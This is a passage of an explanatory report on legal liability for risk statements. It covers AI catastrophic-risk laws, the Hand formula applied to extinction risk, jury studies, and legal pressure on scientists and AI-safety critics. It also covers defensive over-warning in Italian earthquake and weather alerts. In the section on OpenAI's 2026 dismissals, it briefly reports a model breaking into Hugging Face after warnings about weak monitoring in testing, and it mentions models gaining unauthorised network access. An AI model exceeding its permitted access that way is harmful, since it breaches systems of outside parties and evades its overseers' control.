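The act also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The good-faith exception protects a developer from that penalty, but does not stop an injured person from quoting the statement in another suit. A developer that reports a catastrophic risk under the act also comes close to conceding that the risk is foreseeable, because the act's definition of catastrophic risk includes the word "foreseeable".

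New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Union has a voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to estimate the likelihood and severity of the main large-scale risks and to send their reports to the EU's AI Office. The AI Act behind the code is binding, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violating the Act or for supplying misleading information in response to a request. From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules also cover software and let a court presume that a product was defective if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

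Six technology companies agreed in late 2026 to arrange outside audits, which may soon add to the record. If an auditor reports a specific weakness to a company, the company is on notice, much as a dam's owner is after receiving an inspector's letter. A clean report would help the company show that it took reasonable care, although a claimant could still challenge the audit's scope.

### The Hand formula and human extinction

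Judge Learned Hand wrote the best-known formula for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore, and it sank. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of taking precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

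B < P × L

Suppose a developer puts the chance that a new model will kill all eight billion people at 0.001 percent, or one in 100,000. The expected loss is 80,000 deaths. At $10 million a life, roughly the value that American regulators use, that comes to $800 billion, close to the value of OpenAI, which the Florida Attorney General puts at over $850 billion. If six more months of testing cut the chance by a tenth, they would reduce the expected loss by $80 billion, and the formula would require the developer to spend up to that much on them.

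Courts are very unlikely to reason this way. American judges accept that negligence involves weighing likelihood, severity and burden, but they normally ask juries what a reasonably careful person would have done, without any arithmetic. The arithmetic would also be unreliable. With a probability of 0.00001 percent, the expected loss falls to $8 billion, and nobody has a tested method for telling the two probabilities apart.

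A damages claim also needs an injury, and the injury has to be one of the harms that made the conduct careless. In a standard legal example, a man hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it on someone's toe. The man was careless because the child might have shot somebody, so he is not liable for the injured toe. Similarly, a family whose son took a chatbot's bad medical advice has to show that the company was careless about bad advice, and showing that it neglected the risk of extinction is not enough.

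If everyone died, there would be no claimant, court or defendant. Even a survivable disaster could cost more than the company and its insurers could pay, and beyond that point a larger potential loss does not increase what the company can expect to pay. Courts can sometimes prevent harm with an injunction. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the October suits seek to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the company can show that they are aligned with human values. But federal judges will not grant a preliminary injunction unless irreparable harm is likely, and one chance in 100,000 would not meet that test. State courts apply their own rules, some of which are looser under consumer protection laws.

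In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages when a survivable accident showed that an AI developer had also risked a catastrophe too large for any later lawsuit to compensate. The developer would owe these damages even if it had not acted maliciously or recklessly. In a simplified version, a developer that had imposed an expected loss of $800 billion, and whose models were likely to cause ten such accidents, would owe an extra $80 billion for each one. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check on them before anything went wrong.

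The proposal avoids the problem that nobody can sue after extinction by collecting punitive damages beforehand. It still requires an estimate of the probability of extinction, and it conflicts with existing law. Most states reserve punitive damages for serious misconduct. The Supreme Court has said that they should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and in 2007 it barred juries from using them to punish a company directly for harm to people outside the case. A legislature could remove the misconduct requirement, but the constitutional limits would remain.

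### Do juries punish companies that analyse risk?

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to people burned in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. A GM engineer had estimated in 1973 that deaths in fuel-fed fires cost about $2.40 per car, counting each death as $200,000. A judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion. The economist W. Kip Viscusi attributed the jury's figure partly to the company's analysis of fire risks and the cost of design changes, and tested whether other jurors would react the same way.

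Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a car accident scenario. The versions differed in whether the company had analysed the risk beforehand and what kind of analysis it had done. Respondents were more likely to award punitive damages if the company had weighed the risk against the cost of a safety improvement and decided against it. Even a sound analysis did not make punishment less likely. A company that put a higher value on a life, as government agencies do, faced a larger penalty, apparently because the jurors used that value as a starting point for the award. In a follow-up, *Punitive Damages* (Viscusi 2002), the size of awards varied with how lawyers presented the analysis, and mock jurors were unwilling or unable to follow instructions designed to produce economically efficient damages. These results count against Weil's proposal,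 at least if juries had to do the calculation.

In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun thought Viscusi's main result unsurprising after the public anger at Ford, which had decided against an $11 safety change to its Pinto car. There is also a legal reason for the result, since punitive damages depend on what a company knew, and an analysis proves that knowledge. A company that never did an analysis may have been just as careless, but it is harder to show that it consciously accepted the deaths. Viscusi's respondents may have been applying this legal distinction, whatever its effect on companies' incentives.

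Other critics attacked the wider research on juries. In one study, Viscusi and Reid Hastie gave two groups the same facts about a railway company's decision, but told only the second group that an accident had followed. The second group showed strong hindsight bias. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, denied that such results justified changing the system. Vidmar, in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, accused a later book by Viscusi and others of error and overreaching. In 2008 the Supreme Court declined to rely on that research because Exxon, which was then contesting a punitive award, had partly funded it.

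One person's response to a short scenario is also a poor guide to what twelve jurors would decide after hearing witnesses for weeks and deliberating. But deliberation would not necessarily help companies. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* describes experiments in which groups that deliberated gave larger and more variable awards than individuals did.

The experiments most closely resemble the case of an AI developer that measured a danger, calculated the cost of a fix and released the model without it. They provide little evidence about a developer that published a failure rate together with the fix, as OpenAI did in October 2025. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that judges were less prone than jurors to mistaken beliefs about risk, and that jurors made particularly large errors in cases with a low probability of a very large loss.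 An AI catastrophe is an extreme example of such a case.

### Understating the danger

A developer that plays down a risk can face suits from investors as well as users. Fortune (2026) reported in June that several states had subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety while the company prepared to go public. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, the company would have to disclose the Florida suit to investors as a material legal risk.

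Under American law, investors can recover losses if the document a company files before selling shares to the public contained a material misstatement or left out something material that they needed to know. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A safe harbour protects many predictions by companies whose shares already trade, provided they add meaningful warnings, but it does not cover a first public offering. Federal appeal judges in California have also held that a company can mislead investors by describing a danger as something that might happen when it has already happened. After July 2026, OpenAI could not safely tell investors only that its models might one day gain unauthorised access to computer networks.

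Courts decide whether an uncertain event is material by weighing its probability against its size, much as Hand did. Size here means the effect on the company. If OpenAI is worth $850 billion, a 0.001 percent chance of extinction lowers the expected value of its shares by $8.5 million, which few investors would notice. Lawsuits over children's safety would concern them far more, since Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion to settle such claims from nearly every state. Securities law therefore gives a company a much stronger reason to disclose failures with vulnerable users than a tiny chance of extinction.

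A published probability can be misleading even if nobody can prove it wrong. In *Omnicare* (2015) the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a share-offering document can create liability if the speaker does not believe it, or if it misleads investors by leaving out facts about its basis. If a developer told investors that the risk of catastrophe was one in 100,000 while its own safety team put it at one in 100, a claimant could use the internal estimate to challenge the public one without knowing the true probability.

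## Subpoenas, investigations and lawsuits aimed at scientists

Anyone who stands to lose from a risk finding can also target the people who made it. Answering or resisting a legal demand takes money and months of work, so the demand can do harm even if it fails. IARC's glyphosate experts faced subpoenas, records requests and a congressional inquiry over a single classification. The best-documented target is the climate scientist Michael Mann, known for the "hockey stick" graph, which shows temperatures staying fairly steady for centuries and then rising steeply in the twentieth century. The IPCC included the graph in its 2001 Summary for Policymakers.

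### Civil investigative demands

A civil investigative demand is an order to hand over documents before anyone has filed a lawsuit. In Virginia the attorney general can issue one without a judge's approval, and the recipient has to go to court to stop it.

In late 2009 hackers released thousands of climate scientists' emails, and critics read some of them as signs of manipulated data. In April 2010 Ken Cuccinelli, Virginia's attorney general, served two demands on the University of Virginia, where the climate scientist Michael Mann had worked from 1999 to 2005. The demands covered all of Mann's correspondence with various colleagues, according to the ACLU of Virginia's *Rector and Visitors of the University of Virginia v. Cuccinelli (amicus)* (2010). Cuccinelli relied on a law against defrauding taxpayers. According to Augusta Free Press, the theory was that Mann would be liable if he had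 knowingly used manipulated data to win public grants.

A county judge set the demands aside that August, writing that it was "not clear what he did was misleading, false or fraudulent". Cuccinelli appealed and issued another demand. On 2 March 2012 the Virginia Supreme Court ruled for the university, because the law applied to "persons" and a state university, as a state agency, is not one.

The University of Virginia (2012) reported spending $570,698 to win the case. Its in-house lawyers answered to the attorney general, so it had to hire an outside firm, which it paid from private funds. The university had argued that the demands threatened academic freedom, but the ruling did not depend on that argument. A private university is a corporation, so it would probably have had to fight the same demand on its merits.

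### Requests for emails

Emails at American state universities are usually public records. Anyone can request them without giving a reason, and the university has to search for them and decide which ones the law exempts.

The American Tradition Institute, a group that disputes the human role in global warming, used Virginia's records law to request much the same emails. It sued in May 2011, after the university had released about a fifth of the 9,000 pages it had found. Mann, who had moved to Penn State, needed a judge's permission to join the case and oppose the release of his emails.

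The main dispute was over an exemption for research records "of a proprietary nature". The institute argued that this covered only records whose release would cause a financial disadvantage. In 2014 the state's Supreme Court ruled that it also covered harm to recruitment, confidentiality and "free thought and expression", according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Tradition Institute v. Rector & Visitors of University of Virginia*. The institute also had to pay the university's search costs. The ruling interprets only Virginia's statute, and courts in Arizona later ordered the release of climate researchers' emails to the same group under its new name.

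Press organisations had supported the institute, according to ABA Journal's *Climate scientist's emails are shielded from disclosure, Virginia Supreme Court says*. They had good reason to, because reporters depend on the same laws. In 2015, documents Greenpeace obtained through a records request showed that Willie Soon, a researcher who attributed most of the recent warming to the sun, had received more than $1.2 million from fossil fuel interests and had not disclosed it in many papers. Those documents mostly concerned money, and Virginia's exemption was written for research records. A legislature could require universities to publish every grant and consulting contract while protecting drafts and arguments between colleagues. That rule would have revealed Soon's funding without exposing Mann's emails, though it would miss some misconduct that appears only in emails.

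### Congressional inquiries and loss of funding

A committee of the US Congress can subpoena researchers without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In 2023 the House Judiciary Committee, chaired by Jim Jordan, demanded records from universities whose staff studied online misinformation. During the 2020 election, researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington had tracked false claims about voting and reported some of them to social media companies. Jordan accused them of helping the government censor Americans. The researchers replied that the companies made their own decisions and, by the researchers' count, had labelled, restricted or removed only about 35 percent of the reported links.

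That May, a health activist and the founder of a right-wing website sued the researchers and their universities. In a related case against the federal government, the Supreme Court ruled in June 2024 that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue because they had not shown that official pressure had caused the platforms to restrict their posts.

By that month the Stanford Internet Observatory, which had led the work, had lost its founding director and its research manager, and press reports put the university's legal costs in the millions of dollars. Stanford denied that it was closing the observatory and said the founding grants were running out. The inquiries probably made new money harder to raise, but how much of the decline they caused is unclear. The University of Washington's centre faced similar demands and continued operating.

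Congress had a legitimate question to ask, because officials had been in contact with both the researchers and the platforms. But a committee can ask it without collecting years of emails, including those of students.

A funder can end research without asking for any documents. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation cancelled grants for work on misinformation, saying the work no longer matched the agency's priorities. Researchers usually have little legal right to keep a grant and no right to have it renewed.

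### Defamation suits

A company can sue a scientist for saying that its product is unsafe or does not work. In 2007 the British cardiologist Peter Wilmshurst criticised a trial of a heart device to a reporter at an American conference. The manufacturer, NMT Medical of Boston, sued him in London, where the law then favoured claimants. The suit ended in 2011 without a ruling on whether Wilmshurst was right, because the company had gone out of business.

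In October 2012 Mann sued two writers and their publishers for defamation. That July the blogger Rand Simberg had called him "the Jerry Sandusky of climate science", referring to a Penn State football coach convicted of sexually abusing children, and had written that Mann had "molested and tortured data". Mark Steyn had then taken up the comparison in *National Review*.

American law requires a public figure suing for defamation to prove actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it was true. Mann's evidence included reports by Penn State and the National Science Foundation that found no misconduct. Simberg knew of both reports and testified that he had good reasons to distrust them.

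In February 2024 the jury found for Mann. It awarded him $1 in compensation from each writer, plus punitive damages of $1,000 from Simberg and $1 million from Steyn. In March 2025 the judge, Alfred Irving, let the verdict stand but cut Steyn's punitive damages to $5,000. He wrote in the D.C. Superior Court's *Omnibus Order on Defendants' Post-Trial Motions* (2025) that punitive damages a million times the compensation were grossly excessive, and that Mann had not connected any loss of grants to Steyn's article. A researcher, John Abraham, had testified that he left Mann out of a project as "too risky", but that kind of harm is hard to value in dollars. Both writers appealed the following month.

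By then Mann owed far more than he had won. The District of Columbia's anti-SLAPP law is meant to stop strategic lawsuits against public participation, which are brought to silence critics. It lets a defendant ask for early dismissal and recover legal fees. Because some of Mann's claims had failed under it, Irving ordered him to pay about $530,000 to *National Review* and $477,000 to Simberg's side. *National Review* later waived its share in return for Mann dropping his appeal against it.

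Irving also penalised Mann and his lawyers for bad faith because they had shown the jury a chart giving one grant loss as $9.7 million after they had already corrected the figure to $112,000. In January 2026 Irving set the penalty at about $28,000, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sanctions Award to Defendants in Mann v. Steyn Defamation Case* (2026).

Mann (2025), in *Update on NRO Defamation Litigation*, stresses that the jury's finding stands and hopes that it will help other scientists. The finding shows that a scientist can prove malice to a jury, but few could afford more than 11 years of litigation to win about $6,000. The case also burdened Mann's opponents. When the US Supreme Court declined to stop it in 2019, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that making someone with a free-speech defence go through a trial "is no small burden", as quoted in Climate Litigation Database's *Mann v.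 National Review, Inc*. Scientists whom companies sue face the same burden.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In an American civil suit, each side's lawyers can subpoena documents from people outside the case, usually without a judge's prior approval. If the recipient objects, the lawyers must either ask a judge to enforce the subpoena or drop it.

In 2025 OpenAI was defending a suit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who opposed its plan to become a more conventional for-profit company. It subpoenaed several small non-profits that had criticised the plan. One was Encode, which had three full-time employees and was campaigning for SB 53, the California law on catastrophic AI risk. Encode had also supported some of Musk's arguments in a brief to the court. In August a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at home at dinner time, according to Goldman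 (2025), *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*.

The blogger thezvi reproduced all nine of OpenAI's requests to Encode in *OpenAI #15*. In several, OpenAI asked about links to Musk or to Meta, a competitor. In others, it asked for all of Encode's funding sources, everything Encode held on OpenAI's governance, and "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53".

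Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether competitors were behind Encode, which had joined the lawsuit without fully disclosing its funding. He called subpoenas routine and said that lawyers normally start with broad wording and then narrow it. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and that its law firm had phoned Calvin before the deputy came. Calvin replied that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics while legislators were still debating the bill. Encode refused to hand anything over, and OpenAI did not pursue the matter.

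Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Musk, since a party may reasonably ask who is paying for a brief filed against it. But the explanation does not account for the request about SB 53, which was not limited to Musk and concerned a bill unrelated to the lawsuit. Even if OpenAI expected to narrow the request, Encode needed a lawyer to negotiate.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had not filed anything in the case, received a similar subpoena. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had talked to about the restructuring. According to The Decoder, Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the company wanted to find out whether the groups' backers held stakes in its competitors. Weeks later, Johnston said insurance brokers had refused to insure the group because of news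 coverage of the dispute, Futurism reported.

These groups campaign on AI policy and do not issue official risk statements. But a developer in litigation could send the same requests to a university laboratory or a company that tests AI models. An independent evaluator with a small staff would be in much the same position as Encode.

### The dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

A company has more power over its own researchers. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, reportedly after checking their personal phones and finding that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. The three said that the company was punishing them for being outspoken about safety and that they had never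 given confidential information to outsiders (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman asking what the three had shared and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that the lawmakers also cited *The New York Times* as saying that, months before an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, two employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. If so, anyone harmed in the breach could use those warnings to show that OpenAI had notice.

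OpenAI has real secrets to protect, and disappearing messages make it hard for either side to prove what the researchers shared. Even a justified dismissal could make colleagues more careful about what they put in writing, which would leave less evidence of what a company knew.

### How many scientists face this?

Surveys have mostly measured abuse and threats. In a 2021 *Nature* survey of 321 scientists who had discussed COVID-19 in the media, 15 percent had received death threats and 22 percent had received threats of physical or sexual violence. Those who were attacked most often were the most likely to say that the attacks had greatly affected their willingness to talk to the media.

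In 2022 the journal *Science* asked 9,585 researchers who had published on COVID-19 about harassment. Only 510 replied, and 38 percent of them, or about 194 people, reported at least one kind of attack. People who have been attacked have more reason to answer such a survey. If nobody who ignored it had been attacked, the true rate would be 2 percent. The true rate is very likely higher, but the survey cannot show by how much. *Nature*'s respondents had spoken publicly, so their answers are weak evidence about scientists who avoid reporters.

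Neither survey helps much in estimating how many scientists receive subpoenas or records requests. These are probably far rarer than insults, and concentrated in subjects where someone has a lot of money or a political cause at stake.

### Protections

American courts recognise no general privilege for academic research, but judges can refuse to enforce a subpoena that burdens researchers too much. In 1982 a federal appeals court refused to make University of Wisconsin scientists give Dow Chemical the notes and data from their unfinished studies of dioxin's effects on monkeys. In 1989 another appeals court ordered a New York medical school to give tobacco companies data behind published studies of asbestos workers, with the workers' identities removed. Unfinished work seems safer than published work, so an official panel's drafts and internal arguments may have some protection.

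Anti-SLAPP laws help people sued for speaking. They do little for someone who only receives a subpoena, and even a successful defendant first has to pay lawyers. Some of these laws are also unsettled. Mann had hoped the District of Columbia's law would be struck down, but the District's highest court upheld it in another case in November 2025, then reversed a dismissal under it the following May, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Britain changed its defamation law in 2013, after campaigns over cases such as Wilmshurst's. The law now protects peer-reviewed articles in scientific journals unless the author acted with malice, but that protection does not cover remarks to reporters, such as Wilmshurst's.

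SB 53 bars large AI developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It does not list outside research groups among the permitted recipients, so the three dismissed OpenAI researchers could not easily rely on it for their conversations with Greenblatt.

For many scientists, the most useful protection is a lawyer they do not have to pay for. Supporters of Mann set up the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund in 2011 to help with his costs, and during his trial its director, Lauren Kurtz, described its work for other climate scientists to NPR (2024). AI researchers at universities can at least turn to their employer's lawyers, but those lawyers represent the university, whose interests may differ from the researcher's once a case becomes expensive.

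## Whether fear of liability makes risk statements vaguer

The judges who rejected the suit over the air near the World Trade Center feared that lawsuits would silence officials, and many scientists predicted a similar effect after the L'Aquila convictions. Prosecutors and litigants pursue only a few experts, so legal exposure would matter much more if it changed what the others were willing to tell the public.

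### Three defensive responses

The hypothesis is that experts who fear legal action give people less accurate or less useful information about a danger than they would on the same evidence without that fear. Suppose a dam inspector privately thinks a dam has a 2 percent chance of failing this year. Out of fear, the inspector might hedge by writing only that failure "cannot be excluded", stay silent by refusing the job or withholding the estimate, or warn excessively by telling the village to leave whenever seepage increases. Only the hedged wording is vague. An order to leave is clear, but it misleads people about how likely the dam is to fail.

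An inspector with very few measurements may honestly have nothing more precise to say than "cannot be excluded", which can look the same from outside as defensive hedging. Hedging is probably defensive if the inspector gives colleagues a more precise estimate than the public, or if the wording becomes vaguer after a court case although the evidence has not changed. Silence is defensive if legal worries keep a sound estimate private. Excessive warning shows up in the statistics, because a smaller share of alerts come true when forecasters lower their threshold without any change in the weather or the science.

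### Italy after the convictions

The day after the trial judge convicted the seven L'Aquila defendants in October 2012, the physicist Luciano Maiani resigned as president of the Major Risks Commission. Two other members and a senior Civil Protection official also quit, saying they could no longer do their jobs effectively, according to AP's *Italy disaster experts quit over quake trial* (2012). About a week later the commission suspended its resignation, which Maiani credited to an encouraging signal from the prime minister's office, according to PreventionWeb's *Italian scientists suspend resignation over quake ruling*. Because the withdrawal was brief and public, it looks more like a protest than a lasting silence. However, the seismologist Warner Marzocchi wrote in *about the L'Aquila trial* that scientists were afraid and would want legal protection before making any public statement.

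An apparent case of excessive warning occurred three months after the verdict. A swarm of tremors had begun on 25 January 2013 in Garfagnana, a mountainous part of Tuscany. On 31 January the national geophysics institute, INGV, suggested in one of its twice-daily notes to the Civil Protection Department that a newly active fault could cause more shocks. The department passed this on, and the province of Lucca told mayors that further shocks might come within hours. One council then advised residents on Twitter to go outdoors. Thousands spent the night in cars, schools and sports halls, and hospitals and care homes emptied, but no strong earthquake came. At 3 a.m. the department circulated a clarification that INGV had not forecast one, according to USB's *Per una Protezione, veramente civile* (2013), a firefighters' union leaflet that reprinted a television report.

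BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* quotes Franco Gabrielli, who then ran the department, calling such alarmism "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila sentence". His spokesperson, Francesca Maffini, said that if scientists thought a risk lay between zero and 40 percent, they would now report 40 to protect themselves. Barga News carried a different account from INGV's president, Stefano Gresta, who described the note as routine and thought its technical wording had alarmed mayors who were probably already tense. On this account the scientists did not exaggerate. The warning became stronger as each office relayed it, and residents were not told in any reported version how unlikely a strong shock was.

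Fear of prosecution is a plausible motive for the mayors, but they had others. Earthquakes had killed people in neighbouring Emilia the previous May. Garfagnana had also been evacuated in January 1985, 24 years before the L'Aquila earthquake, so the L'Aquila trial cannot explain that decision. The head of civil protection, Giuseppe Zamberletti, moved 100,000 people out of their homes on a warning from Enzo Boschi, later one of the L'Aquila defendants. According to Blitz Quotidiano (2013), no earthquake followed, critics attacked Boschi, and Zamberletti was accused of raising a false alarm.

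Gresta also told the BBC that scientists now understood that their role "must be exclusively limited to our results and interpretations". INGV would still report the tremors but stay silent on what residents should do, leaving that to others, though nobody had taken on that task in L'Aquila.

Not all of the commission's leaders became cautious speakers. In January 2017 its chair, Sergio Bertolucci, warned of a possible "Vajont effect" at the Campotosto dam, near L'Aquila, if another strong earthquake struck. In 1963 a landslide into Italy's Vajont reservoir sent a wave over the dam that killed about 2,000 people. ANSA (2017) reported that the commission's deputy head, Gabriele Scarascia Mugnozza, resigned, objecting that people had attributed Bertolucci's words to the commission although the minutes of its meeting did not mention Vajont. No evidence shows that Bertolucci spoke out of legal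 caution. In the L'Aquila case, the trial judge similarly attributed one official's interview to a whole panel.

#### The unpublished weekly probabilities

Italy has a system that estimates the probability of earthquakes over the coming week. Marzocchi (2015) said in conference slides that it updated every day and after any shock of magnitude 3.5 or more, and that it was available to the Civil Protection Department "for internal evaluation". The international commission that the government appointed after the L'Aquila earthquake had recommended in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* that the public have open sources of information. The US Geological Survey and New Zealand's GeoNet publish aftershock probabilities on their websites.

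These differences fit the hypothesis, since American and New Zealand law shields official forecasters from most damages claims, while Italy put seven people on trial. But three countries are a very small sample. *Developing, testing, and communicating earthquake forecasts* (Mizrahi, Dallo and colleagues, 2024) compares the three forecasting systems, which also differ in their models and in how scientists tested them.

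Italy's Civil Protection Department has given a reason unrelated to the courts for its delay in using short-term earthquake forecasts. In *Short-term seismic hazard* (2023), it described three phases (research, evaluation of the models and practical use) and announced that it was starting to work out with the regions, as an experiment, how civil protection could use the forecasts. The scientists' acquittals became final in 2015, so the department could have moved much sooner if the trial had been the main obstacle.

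The forecasts also often give low probabilities that are difficult to interpret and turn into decisions, as *Operational earthquake forecasting in Europe* notes. That problem is better documented than any legal motive, though the two may be connected. The Court of Cassation requires officials to use language that nobody can misread, so an official may well hesitate to publish "one in 300 this week".

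### Weather alerts and volcano advice

The best-known figures on legal fear among hazard officials come from Italian weather alerts. In the summer of 2006, more than 200 millimetres of rain fell in about three hours on Vibo Valentia, in southern Italy, and four people died. The weather model had not predicted the storm, and officials issued no alert. Prosecutors pursued ten people, including a senior civil protection official. A judge dismissed the charges against the official because experts had shown that the available data could not have corrected the forecast. *The legal status of Uncertainty* (Altamura, Ferraris and colleagues, 2011) compared the alerts issued in those years with the number of events in which at least one rain gauge recorded 50 millimetres in an hour.

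| Year | Alerts | Heavy-rain events | Alerts per event | Share of alerts counted as false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 54 | 34 | 1.6 | 37% |
| 2007 | 49 | 9 | 5.4 | 82% |
| 2008 | 80 | 24 | 3.3 | 70% |
| 2009 | 131 | 46 | 2.8 | 65% |

They concluded that officials were issuing more alerts to protect themselves from prosecution, and warned that people would stop paying attention to the alerts. They also acknowledged that four years of data are not robust.

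The rise from 54 alerts to 131 is weaker evidence than it seems that fear of prosecution led to more alerts. Heavy-rain events increased fivefold between 2007 and 2009 while alerts increased less than threefold, so the weather could explain the growth in those years. The share of false alerts also fell over that period, even though the case was still going on. The jump from 2006 to 2007 is stronger evidence, but any weather service that had just missed a deadly storm might lower its threshold, even without a prosecution. The regions had also controlled their own alerts only since September 2005.

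The published shares of false alerts equal the number of alerts minus the number of events, divided by the number of alerts. This assumes that an alert preceded every downpour, which was not true at Vibo Valentia. A stronger test would compare how officials responded to equally severe forecasts before and after the prosecution began, and in regions with and without a recent case.

Altamura and colleagues make a more persuasive argument, borrowed from medical law. Courts judge care partly by what competent professionals usually do. If most officials start issuing alerts at the slightest sign of rain, that becomes the standard, and an official who uses judgement and issues none looks negligent. Excessive warnings could therefore continue long after the original fear of liability had faded.

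Volcanologists have described defensive behaviour without measuring it. In *Implications of legal scrutiny processes*, Bretton, Gottsmann and colleagues (2015) reviewed the laws of countries with active volcanoes and six legal cases, including L'Aquila, but did not survey scientists. They used the political scientist Christopher Hood's account of how people avoid blame, for example by declining to provide a service, following a rulebook to the letter or shifting responsibility to someone else.

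One example of shifting responsibility is the scientific committee that advises the government of Montserrat, a Caribbean island whose volcano began erupting in 1995. From about 2002, after court cases over evacuations, the committee's reports reflected its members' anxiety about liability, and they carry a disclaimer that the government is responsible for decisions. The committee has still published numerical probabilities of what the volcano might do in the following year. Its members seem to have responded to legal worry by stating who decides, which protects them without making their estimates vaguer.

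Bretton and colleagues also quote Gabrielli and a colleague, Daniela Di Bucci, who wrote that an accusatory approach leads people to avoid personal involvement in future legal disputes instead of managing the risk better. Gabrielli and Di Bucci worked for the department whose former deputy head had been convicted, so they knew the pressure firsthand but also had an interest in criticising the trial.

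### Company forecasts and shareholder suits

Companies offer a better test because they publish earnings forecasts and then report the actual figures. Shareholders often sue when a forecast proves wrong. Congress created a safe harbour for company predictions in 1995.

Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward‐Looking Information*, studied 523 computer and drug companies before and after the change in the law. Afterward, more of the companies issued forecasts, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger among companies that faced a higher risk of lawsuits, and the forecasts became no less accurate. An earlier version of the research covered 1,178 forecasts from 1994 and 1996. Stanford Business School (1998) reported that it found signs that managers, particularly in computer and software companies,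 gave narrower, less vague ranges once they had protection. The Securities and Exchange Commission, by contrast, had reported that the law had little effect.

This supports the hypothesis, though not conclusively. The technology industry was booming in 1996, and the companies most likely to face lawsuits may also have had the most good news to announce. Comparing companies in different countries avoids that problem but has others. In 2002 the accounting researchers Stephen Baginski, John Hassell and Michael Kimbrough compared American companies with Canadian ones, which face fewer shareholder suits. Canadian managers issued forecasts more often, and their forecasts were more precise and looked further ahead. American managers were relatively more likely to issue forecasts when earnings were falling.

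Legal risk may not silence people in general. Houston, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, used three legal events that changed some companies' risk of being sued, and compared those companies with similar ones. Companies published more forecasts when they expected more legal risk and fewer when they expected less, and most of the change was in forecasts of bad news. Shareholders typically sue after an unpleasant surprise, so a manager can reduce the risk of a lawsuit by announcing bad news early.

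The two findings are compatible if the effect of liability depends on which behaviour the law punishes. Penalising mistaken predictions discourages predictions, and a safe harbour encourages them again, while penalising withheld bad news encourages warnings. Most of the prosecutions over disasters concerned missing or late warnings, so on this evidence fear of liability should lead officials to give excessive warnings more often than to keep quiet. The L'Aquila case is the main exception because De Bernardinis was convicted for a false reassurance, and the obvious way to avoid that charge is to stop reassuring people.

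Legal caution also does not always produce empty phrases. The safe harbour rewards meaningful warnings, and Nelson and Pritchard (2007), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, found that companies at greater risk of lawsuits published more cautionary language, revised it more from year to year and wrote it more readably.

These findings are a better guide to the direction in which experts might respond than to the size of the response. Managers usually know a lot about their company's coming results, investors can check the forecast within months, and a forecast can move the share price. None of this applies to a panel estimating the chance of a rare disaster, and its members seldom earn anything by speaking.

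### Defensive medicine

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order tests or treatment mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Comparing doctors who order more care with those who order less would not show this, because some doctors have sicker patients. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found a better comparison in the American military. Service members on active duty could not sue over treatment in military hospitals, but their relatives could, and everyone could sue over treatment in civilian hospitals. When hospitals on military bases closed, some patients had to switch to civilian hospitals.

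Frakes and Gruber found suggestive evidence that spending on hospital stays was about 5 percent lower where patients could not sue, with no measurable harm to their health. In an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, one of them said that much of the difference seemed to come from fewer diagnostic tests and that the overall effect was limited.

A forecaster who issues an extra alert is like a doctor who orders an extra scan, because someone else bears most of the burden. The study therefore supports the idea that legal fear leads to excessive precaution, though the effect may be modest. It does not show whether doctors who fear lawsuits explain risks to patients more vaguely. The threat is also different, since American doctors usually have insurance against damages, while nobody can insure against a prison sentence.

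### Whether a number protects its author

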